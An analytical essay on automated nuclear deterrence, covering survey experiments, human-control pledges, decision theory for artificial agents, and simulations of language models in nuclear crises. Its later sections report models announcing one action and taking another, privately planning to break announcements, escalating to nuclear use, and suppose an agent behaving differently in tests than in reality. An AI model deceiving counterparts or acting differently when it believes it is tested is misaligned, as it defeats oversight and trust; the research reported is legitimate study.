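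The first study, in September 2023, had 800 British participants, each of whom read one of the two versions. Those who read about the automated system put the chance of nuclear use about 12 percentage points higher than those who read that Putin would decide. They were also more likely to strongly oppose crossing the red line (20%, compared with 10.9% of the other group). Even so, between 42% and 47% of participants supported crossing it, depending on the version.

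The automated version had bluntly stated that a computer rather than Putin would make the final decision. In the second study, with about 1,060 members of the public in February 2024, the researchers removed that sentence and its counterpart in the other version. Automation still raised the perceived chance of nuclear use. Its effect on support for crossing the red line was in the expected direction but no longer statistically significant.

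In October 2024, 117 members of the British Parliament took part in the third study. Because the group was small, each MP read both versions, in random order. The results were almost the reverse of the second study's. MPs were about 9 percentage points less likely to support crossing the red line when the threat was automated, but they put the chance of nuclear use at about 39% for both versions.

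| | First study (800 public) | Second study (about 1,060 public) | Third study (117 MPs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did automation make nuclear use seem likelier? | Yes, by about 12 points | Yes | No significant difference |
| Did it make people less willing to cross the red line? | Yes | No significant difference | Yes, by about 9 points |

A later article, *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026), summarises the research as showing that automation made the threats more credible and people more willing to back down. Only the first study found both effects.

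The MPs backed down without finding the automated threat more credible, which fits poorly with the theory behind the experiments, that people back down because automation makes a threat more credible. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have been less sure of their estimates for a new technology, or may have thought it would be easier to justify giving way to a machine that nobody could bargain with. The study did not test either explanation. With only 117 participants, chance could also account for some of the difference.

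The MPs put the chance of a launch at only 39%, even after reading that intelligence agencies had confirmed the automated system was on. If the system worked as described, a launch would be close to certain once NATO crossed the line. The MPs may have suspected a hidden override, a bluff or a malfunction. Real governments would have weaker evidence and might be even more doubtful.

Members of the public also thought an automated system was more likely to fire by accident (by about 13 percentage points in the first study), while MPs saw no significant difference. Fear of accidents could discourage a government from building such a system, but it could also make the target more willing to give way, as with Schelling's rocking boat.

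These experiments tested coercion, not retaliation after a first strike. In the scenario, Russia is an invader trying to keep what it has taken, and it still has its cities, its government and a great deal to lose. Its automated threat is to use nuclear weapons first, which is much harder to believe than a threat to avenge a devastated homeland. There was therefore more doubt for automation to reduce than there would be in the attack game. Participants also acted as a country deciding whether to help an ally, rather than whether to launch an unprovoked nuclear attack. The results make it plausible that automation can strengthen a threat, but they do not show how much, if anything, it would add to the fear of a second strike.

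Kahn's machine was meant to protect the country that owned it. His example leaves out the danger that an aggressor could use a similar machine to protect a conquest, so that any attempt to reverse the conquest would automatically lead to nuclear war.

### Promises to keep humans in control

By late 2026, most nuclear-armed states had said they would not hand the launch decision to a machine. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, a fact sheet last reviewed in July 2026, lists statements by the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, India and Pakistan. It has no entry for Israel or North Korea, the other two nuclear-armed states.

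Nuclear powers have worded their statements on human control differently. Britain, France and the United States jointly promised in 2022 to keep human control over all actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions to use nuclear weapons. In May 2026 the Trump administration said it would keep a human in the loop "in all cases". In November 2024 the presidents of China and the United States affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and China said in a white paper a year later that humans must take ultimate responsibility. Schwartz and Horowitz noted that Russia, which makes the threat in their scenario, had given no such pledge. Russia has since reported to the 2026 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty that human judgement plays a decisive role in its handling of nuclear weapons, under strict oversight by its highest leaders.

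The scope of these promises is less clear. Under definitions the US Department of Defense adopted in 2012, a weapon has a human in the loop if an operator must select the target and authorise the attack. It has a human on the loop if it can act alone but an operator can intervene. Kahn's machine would meet neither definition. Perimeter might meet the first, because an official in the bunker had to authorise the launch. A state could therefore keep or build such a system and truthfully say that a human makes the decision.

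The Arms Control Association found no agreed definitions or guidelines for using AI in nuclear operations, and no active talks among the major nuclear powers on how to put the principle into practice. Its director, Daryl Kimball, argued in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) that keeping a human in the loop is necessary but not enough, because a commander under pressure may choose from options drawn up by an algorithm and trust them too readily. Kimball wants a formal, ideally binding, commitment to human control, and technical talks on "firebreaks" that would block AI-enabled actions leading to nuclear escalation. He also wants states to give up plans for prompt retaliation, which would relieve some of the time pressure that makes automation attractive.

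The promises would be difficult to verify, since no government is likely to let its rivals inspect the software in its command system. But they may still discourage automated threats, because a secret machine would deter nobody. To frighten an enemy with it, a government would have to reveal it, at least privately, and so admit to having broken its word. That might not stop a government determined to use such a threat, but it would add to the political damage.

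Progress towards anything firmer has been slow. The last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces, New START, expired in February 2026 without a successor. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) suggests that agreements on AI in nuclear forces may be easier to reach than other kinds of arms control. When the American, Chinese and Russian presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November, they reaffirmed that a nuclear war must never be fought and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They set no date for the dialogue and made no arms-control commitments, according to *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, 2026).

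## Artificial agents that can reconsider their threats

Kahn's imaginary computer would set off its device as soon as its sensors registered five nuclear explosions. An attacker who knew the program could predict the response, because the computer only counts explosions. Suppose a government instead assigns deterrence to an artificial agent that can plan, predict what others will do and reason about its own choices. The agent announces that it will retaliate against any attack. If an attack comes, it can consider what retaliation would now achieve, just as a president could.

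Kavka credited Schelling with noticing that a defender may gain from being irrational, having fewer options or lacking information. A simple trigger's threat is credible because the trigger has almost no options and very little information, an advantage that a more capable agent lacks.

### How reflection could dissolve the threat

The problem arises for an agent that threatens only because threatening is useful. The argument has seven steps.

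1. The agent adopted its threat only as a means of preventing an attack, and places no value on retaliation itself.
2. Once an attack has happened, retaliation cannot prevent it and sets back the agent's other aims.
3. The agent can revise its plans after the attack.
4. It judges each act by what that act will bring about from then on.
5. So it will not retaliate.
6. The attacker can foresee this.
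7. So the threat does not deter the attacker.

This is the old argument against the credibility of a second strike, applied to software instead of a human leader. An attacker has less reason to be cautious if the software, unlike a president, would never retaliate out of anger or hatred.

The first step will not be true of every artificial agent. If developers rewarded an agent during training for carrying out threats in exercises, it might come to value carrying them out, or do so from habit. It would then resemble the vengeful defender in the attack game. The argument applies to an agent that worked out for itself that a threat would be useful, or that knows its developers gave it the threat only because it would be useful.

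### Whether the agent can change its mind

An agent can still reach new conclusions after its developers freeze its software, just as a chess program with fixed code drops a planned move when the position changes. To make the threat firm, the developers would have to fix the agent's response to an attack in advance, which would stop it from reasoning about that response.

An agent that expects to decide to retaliate may still be unable to threaten retaliation sincerely. Gauthier thought that anyone who plans to consider an option has already committed herself to choosing it if it proves best. On this view, an agent that plans to consider holding fire after an attack cannot sincerely threaten to retaliate, even if it is quite sure that it will never judge holding fire to be better.

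An agent that can edit its own code might delete its option to reconsider, or hand control to a simple trigger. This could be easier for software than for a person, who cannot remove a thought at will. But an agent that can rewrite itself once can usually do so again, unless the first change removed that ability. Speed also makes the threat less credible, because a fast program may have ample time to reconsider in the few minutes that would be too short for a human commander.

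The people in charge of the agent can also reconsider. If they can still shut it down, it has the same weakness as any automatic system with an override, even if the agent itself would never back down.

### Judging acts and choosing policies

The fourth step, that the agent judges each act by its consequences from then on, is a claim about decision theory. Under causal decision theory, an agent chooses the act with the best causal consequences, given what it has observed. After an attack in the attack game, the agent holds back, because retaliating has a payoff of −110 and holding back has a payoff of −100. Under evidential decision theory, an agent chooses the act that would be the best news. It also holds back here, because it already knows about the attack.

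Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) proposed a rival decision theory in *Functional Decision Theory*. Their agent considers everything that would change if its decision procedure gave a different answer, including other people's predictions of that procedure.

Causal and functional decision theory give different answers to Newcomb's problem. A predictor who is right 99% of the time offers an agent two boxes. One contains $1,000. The other contains $1 million if the predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing if the predictor expected it to take both. A causal decision theorist takes both, because the choice can't change what is already in the boxes and taking both adds $1,000. Agents who reason this way average $11,000. Functional decision theory recommends taking only the second box, and agents who follow it average $990,000.

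A second example from the paper is closer to deterrence. A blackmailer has information that would cost both her and her victim $1 million if published. She can start a program that will publish it unless the victim pays $1,000, and she cannot stop the program once it is running. She starts it only if she predicts that the victim will pay. A causal decision theorist who receives the demand pays, since losing $1,000 is better than losing $1 million, so a blackmailer who can predict this starts the program. A functional decision theorist refuses, so a blackmailer who can predict the refusal does not start it.

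The advice depends on how accurate the predictions are. If the blackmailer wrongly expects payment from 0.09% of those who would refuse, a policy of refusing loses $900 on average, which is less than the $1,000 payment. If the error rate is 0.11%, refusing loses $1,100 on average, so a functional decision theorist pays.

Retaliation, like refusing to pay, makes things worse for the agent at the time but can prevent the situation from arising if the other side foresees it. A functional decision theorist in the attack game will therefore retaliate if the attacker predicts its decisions well enough.

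Updateless decision theory, proposed by Wei Dai in 2009, reaches a similar result by choosing a whole policy at once. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) describes a policy as a map from everything the agent might observe to its actions. The agent picks the policy that does best on average, judged before it has observed anything, and sticks to it.

Retaliating is the better policy under the same condition that Gauthier's 1984 theory set for adopting a deterrent intention. Vorobej objected that this condition fails once an attack has happened, but his objection does not apply to the updateless agent, which keeps using the probabilities from before the attack.

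| Theory | What the agent compares after an attack | Does it retaliate? |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | The consequences of each act from now on | No |
| Evidential | How good the news of each act would be, given the attack | No |
| Functional | What would follow if its decision procedure gave each answer | Yes, if the attacker's prediction depended on that procedure and was reliable enough |
| Updateless | The average result of each policy, judged before the attack | Yes, if the policy cuts the chance of an attack by more than about 9% |

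### Objections to both kinds of advice

The obvious complaint about causal decision theory is that agents who follow it invite attack, and they can see this themselves. Soares and Fallenstein point out that an agent whose source code was about to be stolen would pay to bind itself to refuse blackmail, even if its theory judges acts in light of what the agent has observed. If it can't buy a way to do this, it is stuck with a decision procedure it would have paid to escape.

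Causal decision theorists can reply, as Allan Gibbard, William Harper and David Lewis argued, that problems like Newcomb's reward irrationality, so it is no surprise that rational agents do badly in them. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that Newcomb's predictor cares only whether someone takes both boxes, not why. Likewise, an attacker cares only whether retaliation will come, not what theory is behind it. This is a good answer to the charge of unfairness, but it shows only that a disposition to retaliate is worth having. Lewis granted that in his dispute with Gauthier, while still denying that the retaliation would be rational.

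MacAskill (2019), in *A critique of functional decision theory*, objects that the theory violates a basic constraint he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. Roughly, an agent that knows for certain what each option will bring should take the best one. The defender in the attack game has this knowledge after an attack, yet a functional decision theorist may choose −110 over −100. Yudkowsky and Soares accept such results. They think an agent should choose by asking what the whole universe would look like if its decision procedure worked differently, even if that means imagining that an event it has observed never happened.

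This is harder to accept for retaliation than for blackmail, because a blackmail victim who refuses to pay mostly harms herself and the blackmailer, while a retaliating state kills people who had no part in the decision to attack. Gauthier's later worry about threats also applies, since the agent has to retaliate only when its policy has failed.

MacAskill also objects that functional decision theory is deeply indeterminate. What it recommends depends on which events in the world depend on the agent's decision procedure, and Yudkowsky and Soares admit that nobody knows how to work this out from observation. They call this perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. In deterrence, an attacker that ran a copy of the agent's software would be relying on the agent's decision procedure. An attacker that only looked up how often the manufacturer's earlier products had retaliated might not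 be relying on it, in which case the theory gives the agent no reason to fire. An agent in a bunker may be unable to tell which the attacker did.

Academic philosophers have had mixed reactions to functional decision theory. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Wolfgang Schwarz explains why he thinks the theory is wrong, and reports that he refereed a paper on it for a journal, which turned the paper down. A later paper presenting the theory, Levinstein and Soares's *Cheating Death in Damascus*, appeared in *The Journal of Philosophy* in 2020.

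An attacker only needs to know which decision theory the agent will act on, not which one is correct, but an agent that can follow the arguments might change theories. Yudkowsky and Soares think a functional decision theorist would not want to switch, because it would expect agents who switched under pressure to attract more threats. If they are right, reflection would lead an agent to abandon its threat only if it already judged acts one at a time or came to think it should.

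### Programs that read each other

The sixth step of the argument is that the attacker can foresee the agent's change of mind. This is more plausible for software than for people, because an attacker might steal a program but cannot read a president's mind.

Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, studied games in which each player submits a computer program that can read the other players' programs before choosing a move. His main example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Suppose each player submits a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. Both programs then cooperate. If one player submits a different program, the other's program defects and the player who switched ends up worse off, so neither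 has a reason to switch. Tennenholtz calls this a program equilibrium, meaning a Nash equilibrium in the choice of programs.

He also proved that a program equilibrium can produce any outcome the players could reach by their choice of strategies, provided each player gets at least as much as the others could hold it down to. In the attack game, the defender can hold the attacker down to 0 by being ready to retaliate, and the attacker can hold the defender down to −100 by attacking. Peace, which gives each side 0, meets this condition. So does an unanswered attack, which gives the attacker 10 and the defender −100. Mutual inspection therefore makes peace possible but doesn't guarantee it. A program that attacks whatever it reads and a program that never retaliates also form an equilibrium.

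Inspection also has to cover the program that will actually run. According to *Conditional Recall* (2025), such commitments can fail if the other side cannot inspect all of the code or if someone changes it after the inspection. If a defender can rewrite itself after an attack, inspecting it beforehand shows the attacker only what it currently intends to do.

Tennenholtz's programs are also fragile. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, point out that two programs written to cooperate with exact copies of themselves will defect on each other if their code is worded slightly differently. Other researchers have designed programs that cooperate if they can prove that the opponent will, but it may be impossible to prove much about a large neural network. Cooper and her co-authors prefer programs that simulate their opponents to see how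 they act. In an early version by Oesterheld, the program cooperates with some small probability, and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies the result. Two such programs do not simulate each other forever, because eventually one of the nested copies cooperates without running another simulation.

An attacker with a copy of the defender's software could do something similar by repeatedly showing the copy a fake attack. In the attack game, the attacker needs to be confident that the chance of retaliation is below about 1%. If the copy held fire in all of 300 independent tests, the attacker could be about 95% confident of that.

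But the attacker learns something from the tests only if the copy takes them for real attacks, which gives even a causal decision theorist a reason to retaliate. Suppose the agent sees what looks like an attack and thinks there is a probability *s* that it is a copy in a test. If it is, retaliating harms nobody and may persuade the attacker not to attack the real country, saving 100 points. If the attack is real, retaliating loses another 10. Retaliation is therefore better when 100*s* is greater than 10(1 − *s*), that is, when *s* is above about 9%. An attacker that runs hundreds of tests for every real attack would push *s* well above that.

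If the agent can tell tests from real attacks, it can do even better by retaliating in every test but not in a real war. This would be a bluff, and an attacker who suspected it could not trust the test results. Since a nuclear war would be hard to fake in full detail, the attacker may never be sure how the agent would act in a real one.

### How accurate the inspection has to be

*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) studies this middle ground, where each program gets only partial information about the other. The result is Tennenholtz's kind of game if the information identifies the other program exactly, and the ordinary game if it reveals nothing. In the paper's experiments with the prisoner's dilemma, more transparency allowed more cooperation in equilibrium. It also led to more cooperation when programs that earned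 more became more common over time.

In a simple example of deterrence under partial inspection, an attacker reads the agent's disposition correctly with probability *a* and attacks only if it reads "will not retaliate". As in the attack game, the agent loses 100 points if it is attacked and does not retaliate, and 110 if it does.

An agent that will not retaliate suffers an attack whenever the attacker reads it correctly, so its expected loss is 100*a*. A true retaliator suffers one only when the attacker misreads it, so its expected loss is 110(1 − *a*). Being a retaliator pays when

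110(1 − *a*) < 100*a*,

or when *a* is above 110/210, about 0.52. The attacker has to be only slightly better than a coin toss.

The result is very different if answering an attack is much worse than leaving it unanswered, perhaps because retaliation would provoke further strikes or because the agent cares about the people it would kill. If an answered attack loses the agent 1000 points in all, the agent does better as a retaliator only when *a* is above 1000/1100, about 0.91.

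| Accuracy of the attacker's reading | Expected loss if the agent won't retaliate | Expected loss of a retaliator, if an answered attack costs 110 | Expected loss of a retaliator, if an answered attack costs 1000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 55 | 500 |
| 60% | 60 | 44 | 400 |
| 90% | 90 | 11 | 100 |
| 95% | 95 | 5.5 | 50 |
| 99% | 99 | 1.1 | 10 |

Functional decision theory gives the same thresholds, provided the attacker's reading of the agent depends on the agent's decision procedure. An agent that follows the theory and faces an attacker with 80% accuracy would retaliate if doing so meant a loss of 110, but would hold fire if it meant a loss of 1000.

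The example's attacker trusts its reading completely, which would often be reckless. Suppose it starts out thinking that half of all agents are retaliators. After reading "will not retaliate", it should still think the agent has a 1 − *a* chance of firing. With the attack game's payoffs, attacking is worthwhile only if that chance is below about 1%, so the reading must be more than about 99% accurate. Otherwise the attacker should not attack, and the agent that won't retaliate is as safe as the one that will.

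An attacker that thinks retaliators are rare has more reason to rely on inspection. If it starts by assuming that one agent in 200 would retaliate, a reading with 90% accuracy determines whether it attacks. The chance of retaliation is about 0.06% after a reading of "will not retaliate", which makes attacking worthwhile, and about 4% after "will retaliate", which does not. So an agent that would not retaliate is safest when attackers have some general reason to fear agents like it and cannot easily inspect its reasoning.

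*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) cites a result by Kovařík and colleagues that being able to simulate another agent helps when distrust is the only barrier to cooperation, but can leave the players worse off by making new threats possible.

### Racing to commit first

If a visible commitment deters attackers, an agent should make one before the attacker commits itself. The attacker can reason the same way. In the attack game, it could bind itself to attack regardless of the defender's policy. A defender that learned of this before choosing its own policy would see that retaliation could no longer deter anyone, so it would not retaliate and would get −100. If the defender commits first and the attacker learns of it, the attacker does not attack. If each commits before learning of the other's commitment, the attacker attacks and the defender retaliates, leaving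 the attacker with −1000 and the defender with −110.

*The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) argues that this is a general danger for agents that choose only by expected consequences. It calls them bullies, because they will threaten anyone who is likely to give in, and cowards, because they give in to credible threats regardless of how the threats arose. Each agent therefore wants to commit first, which means committing before it learns of the other's commitment, even if the other agent committed earlier. An agent may even gain by refusing to find out whether the other has committed.

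Kokotajlo imagines two advanced AI systems that each think briefly about game theory and then rewrite themselves to punish bullying severely, but with slightly different definitions of bullying. One defines it as demanding more than the share given by the Nash bargaining solution, a standard formula for dividing gains fairly. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, a rival formula that can give a different split. When they meet years later, each sees the other's reasonable demand as bullying, and they are locked into all-out war.

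Kokotajlo argues that even such capable systems might not avoid this problem, because the pressure to commit early is also pressure to commit before thinking hard. Both agents would gain if they learned more first, but each gains by committing sooner. He thinks people seldom fight ruinous battles over threats because they cannot bind themselves so thoroughly. A toddler who threatens to hold her breath until she gets sweets is harmless because she can't make herself do it, but software might be able to carry out its threats. In his view, agents that choose a policy in advance, as updateless agents do, are still in the race, since choosing a policy amounts to making many commitments at once. He was not certain that the problem is a big one.

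The attack game is less dangerous than his example because the two sides run very different risks. Suppose that whichever side waits will find that the other has committed. The attacker should then commit blindly only if it thinks there is less than about a 1% chance that the defender has already committed, since it could gain 10 points but lose 1000. The defender should commit unless it is more than about 91% sure that the attacker committed first, since it would lose only 10 extra points by being too late. A cautious attacker would therefore let the defender commit first. In a dispute over territory or money, where each side has a similar amount to gain, neither has this reason to hold back.

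*CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (DiGiovanni, 2026) gives the example of two AI systems that can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of some resource. Because each system needs time to verify what the other has done, both may lock in their demands before finding out, and the demands would then total 120%.

A waiting period before commitments become binding might help, because two agents that discovered a clash could both withdraw. But either agent could threaten not to withdraw, which may only move the contest to the end of the delay. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a post from April 2025, argued that artificial superintelligence (ASI) could solve the problem. Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument and kept only the more modest claim that the proposed method could stop a small overlap between commitments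 from becoming a disaster.

### Attackers who are mistaken or beyond deterrence

A disposition to retaliate can deter attacks, but if an attack comes anyway, retaliating only does harm. Deterrence can fail when the attacker has misread the agent, believes that it is about to be struck itself, or does not care about the consequences. The inspection example allows for misreadings but assumes that any attacker who reads the agent correctly will be deterred.

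Suppose attackers predict with 95% accuracy whether an agent will retaliate. An attacked agent loses 100 points if it holds fire and 1000 if it retaliates. If all attackers can be deterred, an agent that retaliates loses 50 points on average, and one that holds fire loses 95. If one attacker in twenty attacks regardless of its prediction, the average losses become 97.5 and 95.25 points, so retaliating is now the worse policy. If an agent that retaliates loses only 110 points per attack, retaliating remains the better policy until about 90% of attackers cannot be deterred.

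Designers would naturally want the agent to spare attackers whom no threat could have influenced. MacIntosh's defender, who changes her desires in order to deter, makes the same exception. But an attacker that knew about this exception would have a motive to qualify for it by destroying its own capacity to respond to threats, or by pretending to have done so, and this would bring back the race to commit. In the aftermath of a nuclear attack, the agent would have to distinguish attackers who were always undeterrable from those who made themselves so to escape retaliation.

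Some researchers have recently tried to make failed threats less harmful instead of more credible. DiGiovanni's agenda concerns safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to the parties' bargaining strategies that leave everyone better off whatever strategies they started with. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, study improvements that rest on commitments others can verify only after the event. Such commitments could work between companies that will deal with each other again, but they offer little to a country facing a devastating first strike. The attacker has to believe the threat beforehand, and afterwards there may be nobody left to penalize a broken commitment.

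Another proposal is to give an agent a surrogate goal, something harmless that it cares about as much as what its owners value. Someone can then threaten the harmless thing instead, and if the agent refuses and the threat is carried out, the owners lose nothing important. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) explores this with language models. Some of its prompts instruct a model always to give in to highly effective threats and never to empty ones, such as a deluded person's threat to kill an immortal being. The agent must respond to threats against the surrogate as it did to threats against the real thing, or nobody would have a reason to switch targets.

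In deterrence, the potential attacker would need the surrogate goal. If it feared losing some empty installation as much as losing a city, a defender could deter it by threatening the installation, and retaliation would kill no one. Human governments cannot choose what they fear in this way, but designers could perhaps choose what an artificial agent fears. They would also have to do so in time, since DiGiovanni warns that AI systems, or the people overseeing them, might already have locked in commitments that rule such arrangements out.

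## How language models have handled nuclear threats in simulations

Nobody can write down the rule a large language model follows and work out whether it would retaliate, as decision theorists can for an imaginary agent. Researchers instead put models in simulated crises and record what they choose. The most detailed of these studies is Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), in which three models played the leaders of rival nuclear powers.

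### Payne's crisis game

The players were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Newer models have since overtaken all three. Each pair played six games, and each model also played a copy of itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. One country had about 1,900 warheads and better technology, and the other had about 350 warheads and a much larger army. Nine games had no deadline except a 40-turn limit, and the other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns.

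On every turn, each player chose from 30 options that Payne adapted from Herman Kahn's "escalation ladder". Eight were concessions, the mildest of them symbolic. Others ranged from diplomatic protest to all-out conventional war. The top ten were nuclear, from announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration to attacking the enemy's capital and cities. Payne gave each option a number, from −95 for complete surrender to 1000 for strategic nuclear war, but the models saw only verbal descriptions.

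Both players moved at the same time. Each wrote an assessment of the crisis and its opponent, forecast the opponent's next action, then chose a signal and an action. The signal was a public statement of what the player intended to do, but the action did not have to match it. The side that escalated further gained territory, and a lead of five points ended the game in a knockout.

### What the models announced and what they did

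The gap between signal and action is the closest thing to a measure of bluffing in this research. Payne counted the two as matching when they were within 50 points.

| Model | Action matched the signal | Action went further | Action fell short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 71.7% | 17.8% | 10.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 75.3% | 9.9% | 14.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50.0% | 24.2% | 25.8% |

This standard is loose at the bottom of the escalation ladder, where a player that announced a formal protest and then sent troops across the border would count as having kept its word.

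Claude matched its signals 84% of the time at low levels of escalation, but it went further than it had announced in 70% of its actions in the middle range (200 to 500) and 60% of those above it. Payne recorded no bluffs by Claude at the highest levels, but seems to have sorted the cases by the action taken. If so, a nuclear threat followed by a conventional attack would appear among the low-level actions, where 13% were bluffs, and the figures can't be used to work out how often Claude carried out its nuclear threats.

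The timing also limits what the signals can show about deterrence. According to Payne, a player saw its opponent's signal only on the following turn, together with the opponent's action. A signal could build or damage a reputation, but it arrived too late to deter anything on the turn it described.

In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how often language models kept to their announced actions in games unrelated to war. In each of ten rounds, groups of five agents made private plans, announced their actions, heard the other announcements and then acted. GPT-5.2 broke its announcements 15% of the time in one game and 97% in another. Claude Opus 4.6's rate ranged from 0% to 62%. In the games where agents broke the most announcements, they had usually already described the deviation in their private plans.

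Breaking an announcement sometimes helped the whole group. In a game where diners split the bill, GPT-5.2 agents nearly always ordered the expensive meal after announcing the cheap one. Agents running Meta's Llama 4 Maverick ordered the cheap meal after announcing the expensive one, and all ended up better off. Claude broke every announcement in the first round of this game but only 6% in the second, after seeing the results.

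A model's record of keeping its word in one setting is a poor guide to whether it will do so in another. The agents' announcements also differed from a threat of pointless retaliation, because they concerned ordinary moves rather than a punishment that would hurt the punisher. *Empty Commitments* (2026) concerns a different failure, in which agents promise things they have no means of doing. An example would be an agent that threatened retaliation but controlled no missiles.

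### How opponents responded

Payne identified 268 nuclear-level actions after which the opponent had another turn. Opponents de-escalated after 25% of them, and after only 18% of those at or above the level of tactical nuclear use. An appendix gives the second figure as 4 out of 28, or 14%, a sample so small that one more case would make it 18%. Players also issued 285 explicit conditional threats of the form "if you do this, I will do that", and opponents de-escalated after 27% of them.

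Payne concludes that nuclear threats rarely deterred opponents. But the figures measure whether the opponent pulled back, and Schelling had argued that it is harder to make an enemy stop than to keep it from starting. If a player threatens to answer any nuclear attack in kind, and its opponent continues a conventional offensive without using nuclear weapons, the threat may have worked, yet it would count as a failure because the opponent did not de-escalate. Knowing how often players de-escalated without being threatened would also help. If that rate were 10%, a rate of 25% after threats would look like a considerable success.

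The numbers only weakly support Payne's plausible claim that the few successes came from players that had already shown they would act. Claude, which often did more than it announced, made an opponent back down after 1 of its 12 uses of nuclear weapons. GPT-5.2, the most restrained player in the games without deadlines, did so after 2 of 7, perhaps because nobody expected it to go that far. The two models' conditional threats succeeded at about the same rate (29% for Claude and 27% for GPT-5.2), although GPT-5.2 made seven times as many and often failed to follow through.

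### A reputation for restraint

GPT-5.2 lost all four games it played without a deadline against the other models. It usually signalled restraint and acted accordingly, and its opponents came to rely on this. In one game, Claude wrote that GPT-5.2 had bluffed about nuclear weapons twice and that its credibility was "shattered". Payne interprets this pattern as GPT-5.2 having gained a credible reputation for passivity, which invited attack.

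The defeats alone do not prove this, because the rules gave territory to whichever side escalated further. A restrained player would have lost ground even to an opponent that had formed no opinion of that player. The opponents' written reasoning, which resembles the attacker's in the attack game, is better evidence.

With a deadline, GPT-5.2 won six games out of eight and used tactical nuclear weapons in every one. In one game against Gemini, it mostly held back for 18 turns, then on turn 19 announced a series of tactical nuclear strikes and chose that move. Gemini had forecast a conventional attack, reasoning that its opponent "is bluffing". A rule that simulated accidents then raised the strikes to an all-out nuclear attack, and the game ended. Gemini misjudged what would happen despite having GPT-5.2's long record of restraint as evidence. A real attacker that needed to be 99% sure of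 escaping retaliation would take a similar risk if it relied on the defender's past behaviour.

Payne suspects that OpenAI's training made GPT-5.2 reluctant to escalate, but that this reluctance gives way under enough pressure. A simpler explanation is the scoring. A player that is behind on the last turn will lose unless it does something drastic, and the game scores defeat by annihilation as no worse than defeat by a few points of territory. In another game, GPT-5.2 reasoned that nuclear use was extremely dangerous but that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat". The games with deadlines also had more alarming scenarios. In one, players were told that whichever side struck first would probably survive and that hesitation meant annihilation. Payne acknowledges that the design cannot fully separate the effects of the deadline and the scenario.

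High credibility also had inconsistent effects. When Claude played itself, each side rated the other as highly credible, and the game reached the nuclear level on turn 4 and ended on turn 7. Payne takes this to suggest that credibility can speed up a conflict. But two copies of GPT-5.2 also rated each other as credible, and they played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling.

### Why other studies found less nuclear use

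Payne's most widely reported figure is that 95% of the games included tactical nuclear use. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) gives the same percentage for threats and signalling, which Payne's paper also reports.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study, gives a different impression. It tested eight models, including GPT-5.2, as advisers to a nuclear-armed state in 76 crises. The models answered each prompt five times, choosing from five options. Every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2% of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. The models recommended nuclear threats far more often, in 8% to 22% of answers depending on the model.

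Much of the gap between 95% and 2% arises because the first figure counts games and the second counts answers. An average game in Payne's tournament involved about 31 decisions, counting both sides. If each decision had an independent 2% chance of being a nuclear strike, about 47% of games would include at least one. A critical post, *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, notes that even the most aggressive model used tactical weapons or worse in at most 11% of its actions.

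The post also objects to the accident rule, under which accidents could only make an action more aggressive. Accidents occurred in 18 of the 21 games, and Payne's totals for each model include them. Two of the three all-out nuclear attacks were accidents that happened to GPT-5.2, and Gemini chose the third deliberately. Counting accidents is a serious flaw in comparisons of the models' most extreme behaviour, but it cannot explain GPT-5.2's deliberate use of tactical weapons.

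The closest thing to a replication is *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, September 2026), which let models describe their moves freely instead of choosing from a menu, and at first gave them no goals. Two nuclear-armed states with a border dispute avoided war, and did so again after one of them received new tactical nuclear weapons. League and Dawson then told that state to settle the dispute on its own terms, which led to nuclear use.

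League and Dawson suggest that escalation comes from the objectives of the game. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, had blamed training data full of deterrence theory and coercive strategy. The two explanations are compatible, since a model might draw on that material only when it is given a goal. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and admit they cannot tell whether the missing goals or the free-form moves made their first two versions more peaceful than Payne's games.

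Payoffs don't fully explain when models recommend nuclear strikes. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) uses a game in which only one of two countries has nuclear weapons, and launching them wins outright. Jensen and colleagues found that some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English, although the game was the same. They also found that, on average, models chose a nuclear threat or strike in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and the option of a strategic nuclear strike raised the rate by about 4 percentage points for GPT-5.2 and 8 for DeepSeek.

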